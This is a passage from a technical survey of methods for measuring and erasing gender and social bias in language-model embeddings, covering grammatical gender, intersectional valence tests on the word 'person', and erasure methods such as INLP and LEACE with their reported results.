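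An SVM or LDA direction separates the groups well but may not be parallel to Δ, so projecting it out can leave part of the difference. In the reverse map example, removing the most readable coordinate did not change the shift along the bias axis.

The researchers take the centroid's success as evidence that grammatical gender is better described as a shift between two populations than as a boundary between two classes. The scores can't support this conclusion, because the noun score measures exactly what the centroid method removes. The method may still be the right choice in practice, because a bias score that compares averages needs those averages to be equal, and general methods of concept erasure build on the same fact.

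The researchers also conclude that templates yield better directions than any use of natural sentences. These are the scores for the plain centroid method, with templates before the slash and Wikipedia sentences after it:

| | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, BETO | 0.980 / 0.966 | 0.921 / 0.914 | 0.949 / 0.939 |
| Spanish, mBERT | 0.977 / 0.970 | 0.783 / 0.812 | 0.870 / 0.884 |
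| Spanish, XLM-R | 0.957 / 0.948 | 0.829 / 0.859 | 0.888 / 0.901 |
| French, CamemBERT | 0.989 / 0.982 | 0.784 / 0.729 | 0.875 / 0.837 |
| French, mBERT | 0.968 / 0.957 | 0.767 / 0.742 | 0.855 / 0.836 |
| French, XLM-R | 0.980 / 0.964 | 0.759 / 0.778 | 0.855 / 0.860 |

Templates give a higher noun reduction than Wikipedia sentences in all six settings, but never by more than 0.016. On the harmonic score, the researchers' main measure, Wikipedia sentences score higher in three of the six. The averages are nearly equal, at 0.882 for templates and 0.876 for Wikipedia.

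A variant of the method gave less weight to examples that seemed contaminated with semantic gender. For CamemBERT with templates, one version of the weighting raised occupation preservation from 0.784 to 0.851 but lowered noun reduction from 0.989 to 0.900. Some drop in noun reduction is expected because the difference between weighted averages no longer points exactly along Δ.

Higher preservation may not always be better. Suppose the two forms of an occupation are 1.0 apart on the semantic axis, and 0.2 of this comes from the same grammatical agreement that separates inanimate nouns. A perfect correction would remove that 0.2, so the ideal preservation score is 0.8, and a method that scores 1 has not removed the grammatical part of the difference.

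Neither score measures a stereotype. The gap between "enfermero" and "enfermera" contains grammatical and factual gender. A stereotype about nurses would move both forms the same way and leave the gap unchanged. Testing for social bias would require the midpoint of each pair, as in the example based on Zhou's measure. The midpoint for nurses should lean more toward women than the midpoint for engineers, and a good correction should preserve that difference.

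### Does grammatical gender change how people describe things?

Removing grammatical gender from embeddings makes sense if it is a confounder, but it could also be a mediator. According to one hypothesis, speakers think of objects as masculine or feminine because of the grammatical gender of the nouns. In a well-known experiment, German speakers, whose word for "bridge" is feminine, described bridges with stereotypically feminine adjectives, while Spanish speakers, whose word is masculine, chose stereotypically masculine ones. Later studies failed to replicate this result. If the hypothesis were true, stereotypes about women would spread to feminine nouns through grammar, and removing grammatical gender would also remove part of the stereotype.

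*On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020) reports a correlation in written text between the gender of inanimate nouns and the adjectives that describe them. The nouns' meanings could produce this correlation, since *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019) found that the gender of inanimate nouns correlates with their meaning in 18 languages. For example, if most names of fruit in a language were feminine, "ripe" would describe feminine nouns more often, even if speakers paid no attention to gender.

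Stanczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, tried to separate the two explanations. In their causal model, a noun's meaning can influence both its gender and its adjectives, and gender can also influence the adjectives directly. To isolate the direct influence, they estimated which adjectives would appear if every noun kept its meaning but had the same gender g:

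p(a | do(G = g)) = Σ p(a | g, n) p(n)

Here a is an adjective, n is a noun's meaning, and the sum runs over all nouns. The "do" marks a gender that the researcher sets rather than observes. If these distributions are the same for every gender g, gender has no direct effect. They measured the difference as mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the gender reduces uncertainty about the adjective.

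The data were inanimate nouns and their adjectives from Wikipedia in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. The Spanish set had 953 nouns and about 7.5 million noun–adjective pairs. Stanczak and colleagues reduced adjectives to their dictionary forms, so "blanco" and "blanca" counted as the same word and gender agreement alone could not create a difference. They represented meaning with word2vec vectors trained on text without adjectives, and separately with vectors built from WordNet.

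Without controlling for meaning, grammatical gender carried between 0.24 and 0.55 bits of information about the adjective. With meaning controlled, no estimate was above 0.0008 bits. In Spanish, with word2vec vectors, the estimate fell from 0.238 to 0.00005 bits. The remaining effect was tiny but statistically distinguishable from that of a model with shuffled genders in all five languages, although the abstract calls it insignificant.

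However, the method might understate the effect. Almost every noun has only one gender, so the data contain no examples of "mesa" as a masculine noun, and the model has to infer from other nouns which adjectives would describe it. The model also gains little from a separate gender input if it can identify a noun from its meaning vector. If that vector contains traces of gender, the model could attribute some of gender's effect to meaning. Stanczak and colleagues expect such traces to inflate the estimate instead. The WordNet vectors, which don't come from text and so should contain fewer traces, gave even smaller estimates, which is evidence against the traces being the main reason the estimates are small. But the similarities between WordNet vectors correlated poorly with human ratings (only 0.23 in Spanish).

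The result suggests that grammatical gender has little direct influence on which adjectives people choose for objects, at least for common nouns in Wikipedia. It doesn't prove that meaning determines gender, because that direction of influence is an assumption of the causal model.

Onnis and Lim (2024), in *Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages*, studied 26 gendered languages and found that inanimate nouns lie closer to "male" or "female" according to their grammatical gender. The effect persisted when they compared the same noun across languages, which holds meaning roughly constant. Ordinary embeddings are trained on text in which "blanco" and "blanca" are separate words, so they can pick up gender from agreement even if speakers choose the same adjectives for nouns of both genders. For objects, grammatical gender therefore looks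 much more like a confounder than a mediator, and removing it should leave most of the social bias intact.

Removing the grammatical gender direction is still risky because grammatical gender correlates with meaning. In Spanish, "moda" (fashion) is feminine and "baloncesto" (basketball) is masculine, and both match a stereotype. A direction estimated from lists with many such nouns would contain some of the bias that the researcher wants to keep. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan avoided this in their test by pairing nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders. Estimating the direction from such pairs would be a sensible next step.

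In a study of how a system behaves, the effect of grammar may matter even when it doesn't come from a human stereotype. *Beyond Content* (2025) found that grammatical gender in a prompt changes the share of men and women in generated images. The change doesn't always match the grammatical gender. With DALL-E 3, the share of women was 28 percentage points lower for feminine forms in German, and 25 points lower in Russian, than for the English prompts.

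## The word "person" in otherwise identical sentences

English adjectives don't agree with nouns in gender, so a researcher can hold grammar constant by writing sentences that differ in a single word. SEAT's templates did this with names, but the name was also the word being tested, and two names can differ in frequency or spelling as well as in stereotype. In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) instead measured the vector of a word that stays the same, "person", in phrases that describe someone as, for example, cisgender or transgender, and compared how pleasant it was in each.

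The method relies on context changing a word's vector, which Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) had tested in GPT-2 in *VAST*. They placed words in neutral sentences ("This is ...") and in sentences that clashed with the word's tone, for example by putting a pleasant word after "It is very unpleasant to think of". They compared the pleasantness of each word's vector with human ratings of the word. In layer 8 of 12, the correlations for the two kinds of sentence were within 0.01 of each other. In layer 11, the correlation was 0.76 in neutral sentences but 0.55 in clashing ones, so the context had changed the vectors by that layer.

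### Twelve adjectives before one noun

Omrani Sabbaghi and her co-authors used phrases such as "a young thin tall smart educated literate affluent white heterosexual Christian cisgender male person". Each adjective has a counterpart: old, fat, short, stupid, ignorant, illiterate, destitute, black, homosexual, Muslim, transgender and female. Choosing one word from each pair gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible phrases. Every phrase with "affluent" can be matched to one that differs only in having "destitute" instead. "Person" comes last so that models that process text only from left to right can use all the adjectives. The vectors came from the top layer of five models, the largest of which was GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters.

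Psychologists call pleasantness valence. To find a valence direction, the researchers trained a support vector machine to separate 25 pleasant words (such as "love", "sunrise" and "diploma") from 25 unpleasant ones (such as "murder", "cancer" and "poverty"), entering each word into the model on its own. The classifier's coefficients form a vector u, and the score of any vector v is

s(v) = (v · u) / (u · u)

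This is the coordinate of v along the direction, divided by the length of u. The division affects all scores equally, so it cancels in the effect size:

d = (mean of s over A − mean of s over B) / (standard deviation of s over A and B together)

For social class, A contains the 2,048 vectors of "person" in phrases with "affluent", and B contains the 2,048 in phrases with "destitute". A positive d means that "person" is more pleasant with "affluent" than with "destitute".

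The valence direction may partly reflect grammar, since five of the pleasant words are adjectives but only two of the unpleasant ones are. This could distort the result in an ordinary sample of sentences, but it matters much less here because "person" has the same grammatical role in every phrase. The difference p − q is therefore zero in the formula for the shift caused by grammatical role, (p − q)(v · g).

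### Large dimensions that distort the cosine

WEAT would use cosines to compare "person" with the pleasant and unpleasant words. But in many models, a few dimensions with very large values unrelated to meaning dominate the cosine. Suppose a pleasant word has the vector (100, 1) and an unpleasant word has (100, −1), and only the second number reflects valence. Their cosine is 0.9998, even though their valences are opposite.

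Real models can come close to this. *All Bark and No Bite* reports that one of the 768 dimensions in layer 11 of BERT accounts for 88% of the average cosine between random words. When the researchers removed that dimension, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. In word2vec, removing the top dimension made almost no difference. The dominant dimensions respond strongly to periods and to the first position in the input, and setting them to zero in the final layer barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. A bias score based on cosines can therefore depend mostly on features that have little effect on the model's behavior.

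Wolfe and Caliskan handled this in GPT-2 by subtracting the average vector and projecting out the top principal components. In the top layer, this raised the correlation with human valence ratings from 0.32 to 0.76. Eight of ten WEAT tests showed more stereotypical bias afterwards. Further experiments suggested that the removed components encoded sentence-level syntax that helps GPT-2 predict the next word. This syntactic information had apparently masked some of the bias, as grammatical gender did in static embeddings.

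With a support vector machine, nothing needs to be removed from the vectors. Its u is a weighted sum of the training vectors, with positive weights for pleasant words and negative weights for unpleasant words that add up to zero. A dimension with the same value for every word therefore cancels out, however large it is. A large dimension that varies from word to word can still affect u, so u needs to be checked against human judgments.

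Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues used 399 words that people had rated for pleasantness. These are the correlations between the ratings and the scores from each model's top layer:

| Model | Cosine | Learned direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| XLNet | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| ALBERT | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| T5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The learned direction does better in all five models, but the gap depends on the layer. In layer 16 of GPT-Neo's 24, the correlations are 0.81 and 0.87. Most words on the list are also either very pleasant or very unpleasant, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a harder test, in which a language model's valence scores had a correlation of 0.71 with ratings of 44,728 English words.

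### Which groups make "person" less pleasant

These are the effect sizes for eight of the twelve pairs. A positive number means that "person" was more pleasant with the first word.

| Pair | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | RoBERTa | T5 | XLNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender / transgender | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Affluent / destitute | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
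| Heterosexual / homosexual | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Smart / stupid | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| White / black | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Young / old | −0.68 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.67 | −0.04 |
| Male / female | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.93 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Christian / Muslim | 0.27 | −0.15 | −0.63 | 0.01 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

Gender identity, social class and sexual orientation have the largest average effects, but the evidence for social class is weaker. "Destitute" means extremely poor, and "poverty" was one of the words that defined the unpleasant end of the direction, so part of the effect comes from the word's definition and isn't social bias in the sense used here. A comparison of "working-class" with "middle-class" would be fairer. The definitions of "transgender" and "homosexual" contain nothing unpleasant, and their pairs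 are the only two of the twelve with a positive effect in all five models.

"Smart" and "stupid" can serve as a check on the method, much as flowers and insects did for CEAT. Since "stupid" is an insult, it should make "person" less pleasant, but in ALBERT and T5 it has practically no effect. T5 has the best valence direction of the five models when words stand alone, so probably little of the adjective's valence reaches "person" in that model. ALBERT also has the largest effect for gender identity, but it is hard to be confident in that result when "stupid" has practically no effect in the same test.

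The order of the adjectives may contribute to these differences. "Cisgender" is two words before "person", while "smart" is nine words before it. The order can make some pairs look more biased than others, but it can't explain why one word of a pair is more pleasant than the other, since both occupy the same place. Testing every order of the twelve adjectives would have required about two trillion phrases.

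Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues tested every order for a smaller set of five pairs in GPT-Neo, using 3,840 phrases. Of the most unpleasant tenth, 99.7% contained "homosexual" and 93% contained "transgender". Of the most pleasant tenth, 94% contained "heterosexual" and 70% contained "cisgender". These two biases therefore don't depend on one order. The result for religion was less stable. "Christian" made "person" slightly less pleasant than "Muslim" did in the long phrases, but "Christian" appeared in 65% of the most pleasant short phrases.

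### How the pairs share the variation

The size of d depends on the other adjectives in the phrase. Because every combination occurs equally often, d²/4 is the share of the variation in s that a pair accounts for by itself. For gender identity in ALBERT, that share is 1.34²/4, or 45%. If the phrase contained only one pair, that pair would account for all the variation and d would be 2, even if the embedding of "person" hardly changed. An effect size of 0.60 therefore measures how much gender identity matters relative to the other eleven pairs, and it isn't comparable to a WEAT effect of 0.60.

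The sum of the shares of all twelve pairs shows how additive the effects are. It is 82% in ALBERT and 87% in both GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, but only 39% in T5 and 48% in XLNet. The rest comes from interactions, in which the effect of one adjective depends on the others. In T5 and XLNet, the average effect of "transgender" may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect in any particular phrase. The study acknowledges that phrases with twelve adjectives are very unlike ordinary text.

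As with CEAT, the p-values don't show whether other words for the same groups would give similar results. "Gay" might give a different result from "homosexual", which many people find clinical or offensive.

### Frequency and word pieces

The swapped words can differ in frequency even when the syntax is identical. The researchers tried to choose pairs of similar frequency, but in Google's collection of English books "transgender" is about 20 times as common as "cisgender", and "Christian" is 14 times as common as "Muslim". If "cisgender" is rare in a model's training data, the model may have a poor vector for it, and the word may hardly change the vector for "person". The gap would then mostly reflect the difference between "transgender" and no information about gender identity. Adding phrases that leave out both words would show whether this is happening.

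Models also tend to split rare words into pieces. In GPT-2, Wolfe and Caliskan found that the valence of unsplit words already correlated with human ratings at 0.70 in layer 0. For split words, the correlation peaked at only 0.46, in layer 8. If one word of a pair has more pieces than the other, it also moves "person" to a later position in the input. This shift occurs in all 2,048 comparisons, so averaging doesn't remove its effect.

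The same problem affects tests with names. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, swapped US first names in otherwise identical, human-written contexts and found that names given mostly to women or to people who aren't white were rarer in the models' training text. A difference between groups of names can therefore come partly from frequency. Jeoung et al. (2023), in *Examining the Causal Impact of First Names on Language Models*, found that a name's frequency has a direct effect on predictions.

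*Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) separated the effects of demographic associations and of splitting names into pieces in tests of social commonsense reasoning, and found that both influenced the models' behavior. In the later *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models that had to choose between two names tended to favor popular ones, but the number of pieces didn't seem to matter. That experiment measured choices rather than embeddings, so splitting could still affect the vectors.

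Matching names on frequency and number of pieces would remove these differences, but it would also remove part of the bias if a group's names are rare because writers pay less attention to its members. A study could report the gap both with and without matching.

### "She is a plumber" in Dutch

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, reversed the design by changing the gender of the subject and measuring the vector of the profession, in Dutch sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" (she is a plumber). They trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books (about 26 million words), then trained a support vector machine on nearly 10,000 occurrences of gendered words, such as "broer" (brother) and "zus" (sister). By the end of the BERT model's training, the classifier separated male from female words with over 92% accuracy.

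Next, they took the final-layer vectors of professions in 5,148 template sentences. They counted a vector as correct if it was on the side of the gender direction that matched the subject's gender. They counted a pairing of subject and profession as stereotypical if most people in the profession had the same gender as the subject, according to Dutch employment statistics. Accuracy was 82.5% for stereotypical pairings and 43.7% for anti-stereotypical ones.

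Much depended on the form of the profession noun. Dutch often has an unmarked form, historically masculine but now used for everyone, and a feminine form with a suffix. A female nurse can be a "verpleger" or a "verpleegster".

| Subject | Form of the profession | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Unmarked | 93% | 40% |
| Female | Unmarked | 60% | 9% |
| Female | Feminine suffix | 97% | 83% |

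The vector's side depended on the profession and its suffix, and hardly at all on whether the subject was "he" or "she". With an unmarked form, 7% of the vectors for professions held mostly by men were on the female side when the subject was male, and 9% when the subject was female. For professions held mostly by women, 60% were on the female side with either subject.

This doesn't show that the vectors stayed still, because accuracy measures only which side of the line each vector falls on. Suppose a profession's coordinate on the gender direction is c, with positive numbers meaning male, and the subject shifts it to c + δ with "he" and c − δ with "she". If c is 2 and δ is 1, the coordinates are 3 and 1. Changing "he" to "she" moves the vector by 2 units but leaves it on the male side. The vector falls on the correct side for both subjects only if δ is larger than the absolute value of c.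 Reporting the difference between the two coordinates, 2δ, would show how much the model used the subject.

The position of the line is also uncertain. A support vector machine divides the classes where a · x + b is zero, but the published score for professions leaves out b. Even with b, a line learned from family words in books may be in the wrong place for professions in short templates. When Schuster and colleagues classified words as high or low in competence in a small version of GPT-Neo, accuracy was 33% with a cutoff at zero and 71% with a cutoff at the average score.

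The suffix result has another possible explanation. The gendered training words included "koningin" (queen) and "barones" (baroness), which have feminine suffixes. The classifier may have learned to recognize these suffixes as well as the gender of the person. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may mix the two, and suggest learning a purely grammatical direction from invented professions such as "blorateur" and "bloratrice".

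The Dutch model is small, and other models do encode gender from the rest of the sentence. Zhao and colleagues found this in ELMo, and Klafka and Ettinger found it in English BERT. The Dutch model may also encode the subject's gender, but along a different direction from the one Klein and colleagues measured.

### When too little variation is a sign of bias

In the experiment with "person", the vector should ideally stay the same, because if "person" is equally pleasant with "cisgender" and "transgender", the model has no measurable bias along that direction. An unchanged vector can be a problem for "loodgieter" (plumber), because the plumber in the sentence is a woman and a model that doesn't use this information keeps its male default.

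A test that measures only differences between contexts would miss this default. In the notation above, the stereotype is c, which cancels when the researcher subtracts one coordinate from the other. If c = 2 and δ = 0, the difference is zero even though the word leans strongly male in both sentences. To detect the stereotype, the researcher must compare the midpoints of different professions, as with the two forms of Spanish job titles. Klein's accuracy scores combine c and δ, so they show the male default but not the size of the shift.

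Wolfe and Caliskan found that the vectors of rarer names varied less across contexts, with a rank correlation between frequency and self-similarity of up to −0.763. They interpret this as overfitting, in which a rare name's vector keeps reflecting the few contexts it had in training, wherever the name appears. If those contexts were stereotypical, a new sentence would do less to correct the association than it would for a common name.

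Splitting could be part of the explanation. When a model divides a rare name into pieces, each piece's context includes the other pieces, which are the same in every sentence. The name's vectors may then vary less even if the model has learned no stereotype. Comparing rare and common names with the same number of pieces would help separate the two explanations.

### Warmth and competence

Pleasantness is a crude measure of stereotypes, because a stereotype can be favorable in one respect and unfavorable in another. The stereotype content model, from social psychology, uses two dimensions, warmth (friendliness and morality) and competence (ability and assertiveness). In a stereotype of women as warm but less competent, the two could largely cancel out on a pleasantness scale. That might be one reason the effects for "male" and "female" are close to zero in four of the five models that Omrani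 Sabbaghi and her co-authors tested.

*A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues, 2022) compared warmth and competence with pleasantness by running CEAT on BERT. European American names were closer than African American names to words for warmth and competence, with medium effect sizes (between 0.5 and 0.8) for both. The effect for pleasantness was small. Between names of European American men and names of Mexican American women, the effect was medium for competence, small for warmth and very small for pleasantness.

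They conclude that pleasantness may understate the bias. This seems plausible, but the larger effect sizes could also come partly from the word lists. The pleasant words include "rainbow" and "diamond", which don't describe people, while the words for warmth and competence mostly do. CEAT also uses cosines, so the large dimensions in BERT could affect the comparison.

Schuster and colleagues used directions instead of cosines in their study of twelve models. They checked their axes by classifying words they hadn't used to build them. In Llama 3 8B, 79% of these words fell on the correct side for warmth and 81% for competence. Female names were closer to friendliness in ten of the twelve models and to morality in eleven. Male names were significantly closer to ability in nine models and to assertiveness in seven. All the names came from lists of the most popular US names of the past century,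 which reduces the problem of rare names but doesn't ensure equal frequency.

The gender differences were fairly consistent across layers, but in some models they reversed in the first or last layer, so measuring "person" only in the top layer could mislead. In the newer models, including the Llama 3 and Gemma families, terms for nonbinary and transgender people were also lower in warmth than the average for male and female terms. This agrees with the lower pleasantness of "person" after "transgender", but it is based on only five terms, too few for a statistical test.

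## Erasing gender from embeddings while keeping grammar and factual gender

A template holds grammar constant before the model computes any vectors, while concept erasure transforms the vectors afterwards so that a given class of probes can no longer predict a property from them. Researchers mostly use erasure for debiasing, where they want to remove the stereotype that nurses are women but keep the fact that "she" refers to a woman and that "nurse" is the subject of its sentence. Measuring bias requires the reverse, removing grammar and factual gender while keeping the stereotype. Both uses require a method that can distinguish these properties in the vectors.

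### Removing one direction after another

Projecting out a single gender direction helps only a little. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested a model on pairs of sentences such as "The driver owns a cabinet" and "The man owns a cabinet". The first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, but with GloVe vectors the model predicted that it implied it. When "woman" replaced "man", the model predicted a contradiction. Over about two million such pairs, the average probability of the correct answer, "neutral", was 0.387. Projecting out the he–she direction raised it to 0.480. In BERT, projecting a gender direction out of the full contextualized embeddings did not reduce the bias, though projecting it out of the input layer did.

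*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), by the group behind the syntactic map, removes many directions instead. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan later applied a similar procedure to grammatical gender.

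The nullspace in the name is the set of vectors for which the classifier's weighted sum is zero. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so for a property with two values, n rounds remove up to n dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Removing the learned directions for ten rounds lowered the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked directions from pairs such as "woman" and "man".

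Three WEAT bias tests were no longer significant. But a profession's nearest neighbors still reflected its original bias, though the correlation between the two fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

INLP removes whatever information its labels encode. Ravfogel and colleagues labeled words by their position along the he–she direction, so "mother" and "nurse" could both count as female. Because these labels did not distinguish facts from stereotypes, nothing in the training protects the factual gender of "mother".

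### The cost of overlap

Even with perfect labels, projecting out gender also removes part of any other property whose direction overlaps with gender's. Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0), and a word's vector shifts by (0.6, 0.8) when the word is a grammatical object. The cosine between the two is 0.6. Projecting out gender reduces the syntactic shift to (0, 0.8), which removes 36% of its squared length.

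Erasing a direction reduces the syntactic shift's squared length by a share equal to the squared cosine between the two, so a cosine of 0.1 means a loss of only 1%. But the losses add up over perpendicular directions, and erasing thirty that each have a cosine of 0.1 with the shift would remove 30% of its squared length. This is a concern for INLP, because Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. Removing 300 random dimensions would take away 39% of any direction's squared length on average.

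A probe can still detect grammatical role after this loss, since (0, 0.8) separates objects from other uses. But the loss changes distances and averages, which most bias scores are computed from.

### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that removing a property from the reach of linear predictors takes far fewer dimensions. They proved that three conditions are equivalent:

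- No linear predictor of the property does better than a constant guess, under any convex loss (a class that includes the losses normally used to train classifiers).
- Every group has the same average vector.
- Every dimension of the vectors has zero covariance with the labels.

The first two are linked because a linear predictor's average output for a group is its output for the group's average vector. If all groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average output. With a convex loss, any spread around that output can only make the predictions worse.

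LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the group averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible in mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions in the whitened space that covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula centers and whitens a vector, isolates the part related to the property, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original vector.

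With two groups, it simplifies to

r(x) = x − k(x)Δ, where k(x) = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)

Δ is the difference between the two average vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. The centroid method for grammatical gender also subtracts a multiple of Δ, but the multiple depends on the vector's plain coordinate along Δ. LEACE instead uses k(x), which measures gender along the same direction as linear discriminant analysis.

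LEACE can avoid the 36% loss. Suppose gender and grammatical role are independent in the sample, and every vector is a sum a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8), where a depends on gender and b on role. For a vector (x₁, x₂) measured from the average, k is x₁ − 0.75x₂. The syntactic shift (0.6, 0.8) gives k = 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so LEACE does not change it.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a task from *Null It Out*, in which a classifier predicts a person's profession from BERT's vector for a short biography. The gap in the table is the difference between the shares of women's and men's biographies that the classifier labels correctly, calculated for each profession and combined as a root mean square.

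| | Profession accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Before INLP | 80.9% | 0.184 |
| After INLP | 75.2% | 0.095 |
| Before LEACE | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

LEACE reduced accuracy less, although the two studies started from slightly different baselines. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) had earlier also found advantages in removing gender in a single step. A single projection that removed the difference between the group averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbors of other words less. INLP gave better WEAT scores.

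### What equal averages do not guarantee

As the last row of the table shows, refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors brought back much of the gap, even though no linear predictor could beat a constant guess at gender across the whole sample. LEACE equalizes the average vectors for all women and all men, but not those for female and male nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem and trained each INLP classifier on biographies from a single profession.

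The "candidate" example shows how erasing gender can overcorrect. The word moved 2 units toward weakness when it was an object and 0.5 in sentences about women. The raw gap between women and men was 1.3 because the word was more often an object in sentences about women. Suppose a researcher erases gender with LEACE, and the vectors identify the person's gender perfectly. LEACE then shifts the women's vectors by 1.3 relative to the men's, which reduces the overall gap to zero. But the gap was only 0.5 among objects and among non-objects, so within each group it becomes −0.8, and the word now looks stronger in sentences about women than in matching sentences about men.

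To measure bias, the researcher would erase grammatical role instead. In this sample, objects and other uses differ by 2.2 units, of which 2 come from the role itself and 0.2 from the larger share of women among the objects. If the vectors also identify the role perfectly, erasing it reduces the gap to 1.3 − 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.42, slightly less than the correct 0.5. Fitting LEACE on a sample in which both groups have equal shares of objects, then applying it to the full sample, would give exactly 0.5. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) takes a related approach, imposing the constraint separately within each category of the task.

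A classifier can also be accurate when the group averages are equal. Suppose one coordinate is 0 in every vector for men, while in the vectors for women it is −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both groups average 0, yet a cutoff at −0.5 identifies the gender correctly 87.5% of the time if the groups are the same size. The proof covers convex losses, which don't include accuracy. This hardly matters for a bias score that compares averages, but it could matter for a system that makes decisions with a cutoff.

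### Does the model use part of speech?

Erasure can also test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove properties such as part of speech from BERT's vectors, then had the model predict hidden words. If removing a property harms the predictions more than removing the same number of random directions, the model probably relied on that property. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on it.

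The size of the effect depends on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT-base with 18 categories. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The damage from INLP was greatest in layer 6, while the damage from LEACE was mild until layer 8 and greatest in layer 11. Some of the effect attributed to part of speech in the INLP experiment therefore probably came from damage to other information.

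Both experiments changed one layer at a time. Belrose and colleagues then erased part of speech from the input to every layer of several larger models, refitting LEACE after each layer because every change affects the layers above. This table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier erasure method that does not adjust for correlations between dimensions.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
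|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech removed with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech removed with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

These models depend heavily on part of speech. After the removal, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a method that uses only word frequencies. A researcher who wants to control for grammar should therefore erase it from the finished vectors, just before computing the bias score. Erasing it inside the network would produce a much worse model, whose bias might bear little relation to the original's.

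### Separating "nurse" from "she"

In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) used their orthogonal probes to look for stereotypical and factual gender in separate dimensions. They hid the noun, the pronoun or both in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring".

Their stereotype measure is algebraically the same as Kurita and colleagues' probability score. A positive score means that revealing the noun makes "he" more likely. The average score across BERT-base, BERT-large and a small ELECTRA model was −1.84 for "nurse" and 0.87 for "carpenter".

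They then trained two probes together on each model's vectors. One predicted the noun's stereotype score from the change in the hidden pronoun's vector when the noun became visible. The other predicted the pronoun's gender (−1 for "she", 1 for "he" and 0 for "they") from the change in the hidden noun's vector when the pronoun became visible. The probes shared one rotation of the vector space, but each had its own weight for every rotated dimension. Training tends to push most of these weights to zero, so the nonzero weights show which dimensions hold each kind of gender. The stereotype took up 18 to 80 dimensions, depending on the model.

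The first filter removed every dimension with a stereotype weight above a tiny threshold. The second removed the same dimensions except those with a larger weight for factual gender. Limisiewicz and Mareček computed the average squared score for 104 neutral nouns, such as "nurse", and for 26 gendered nouns, such as "queen". A good filter should lower this average for neutral nouns and keep it high for gendered ones. They also tested whether the models could fill in hidden pronouns in paragraphs that usually gave the person's name.

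| | Neutral nouns | Gendered nouns | Correct pronouns, men | Correct pronouns, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, unchanged | 0.504 | 6.177 | 75.2% | 71.2% |
| Stereotype removed | 0.136 | 2.914 | 73.3% | 53.1% |
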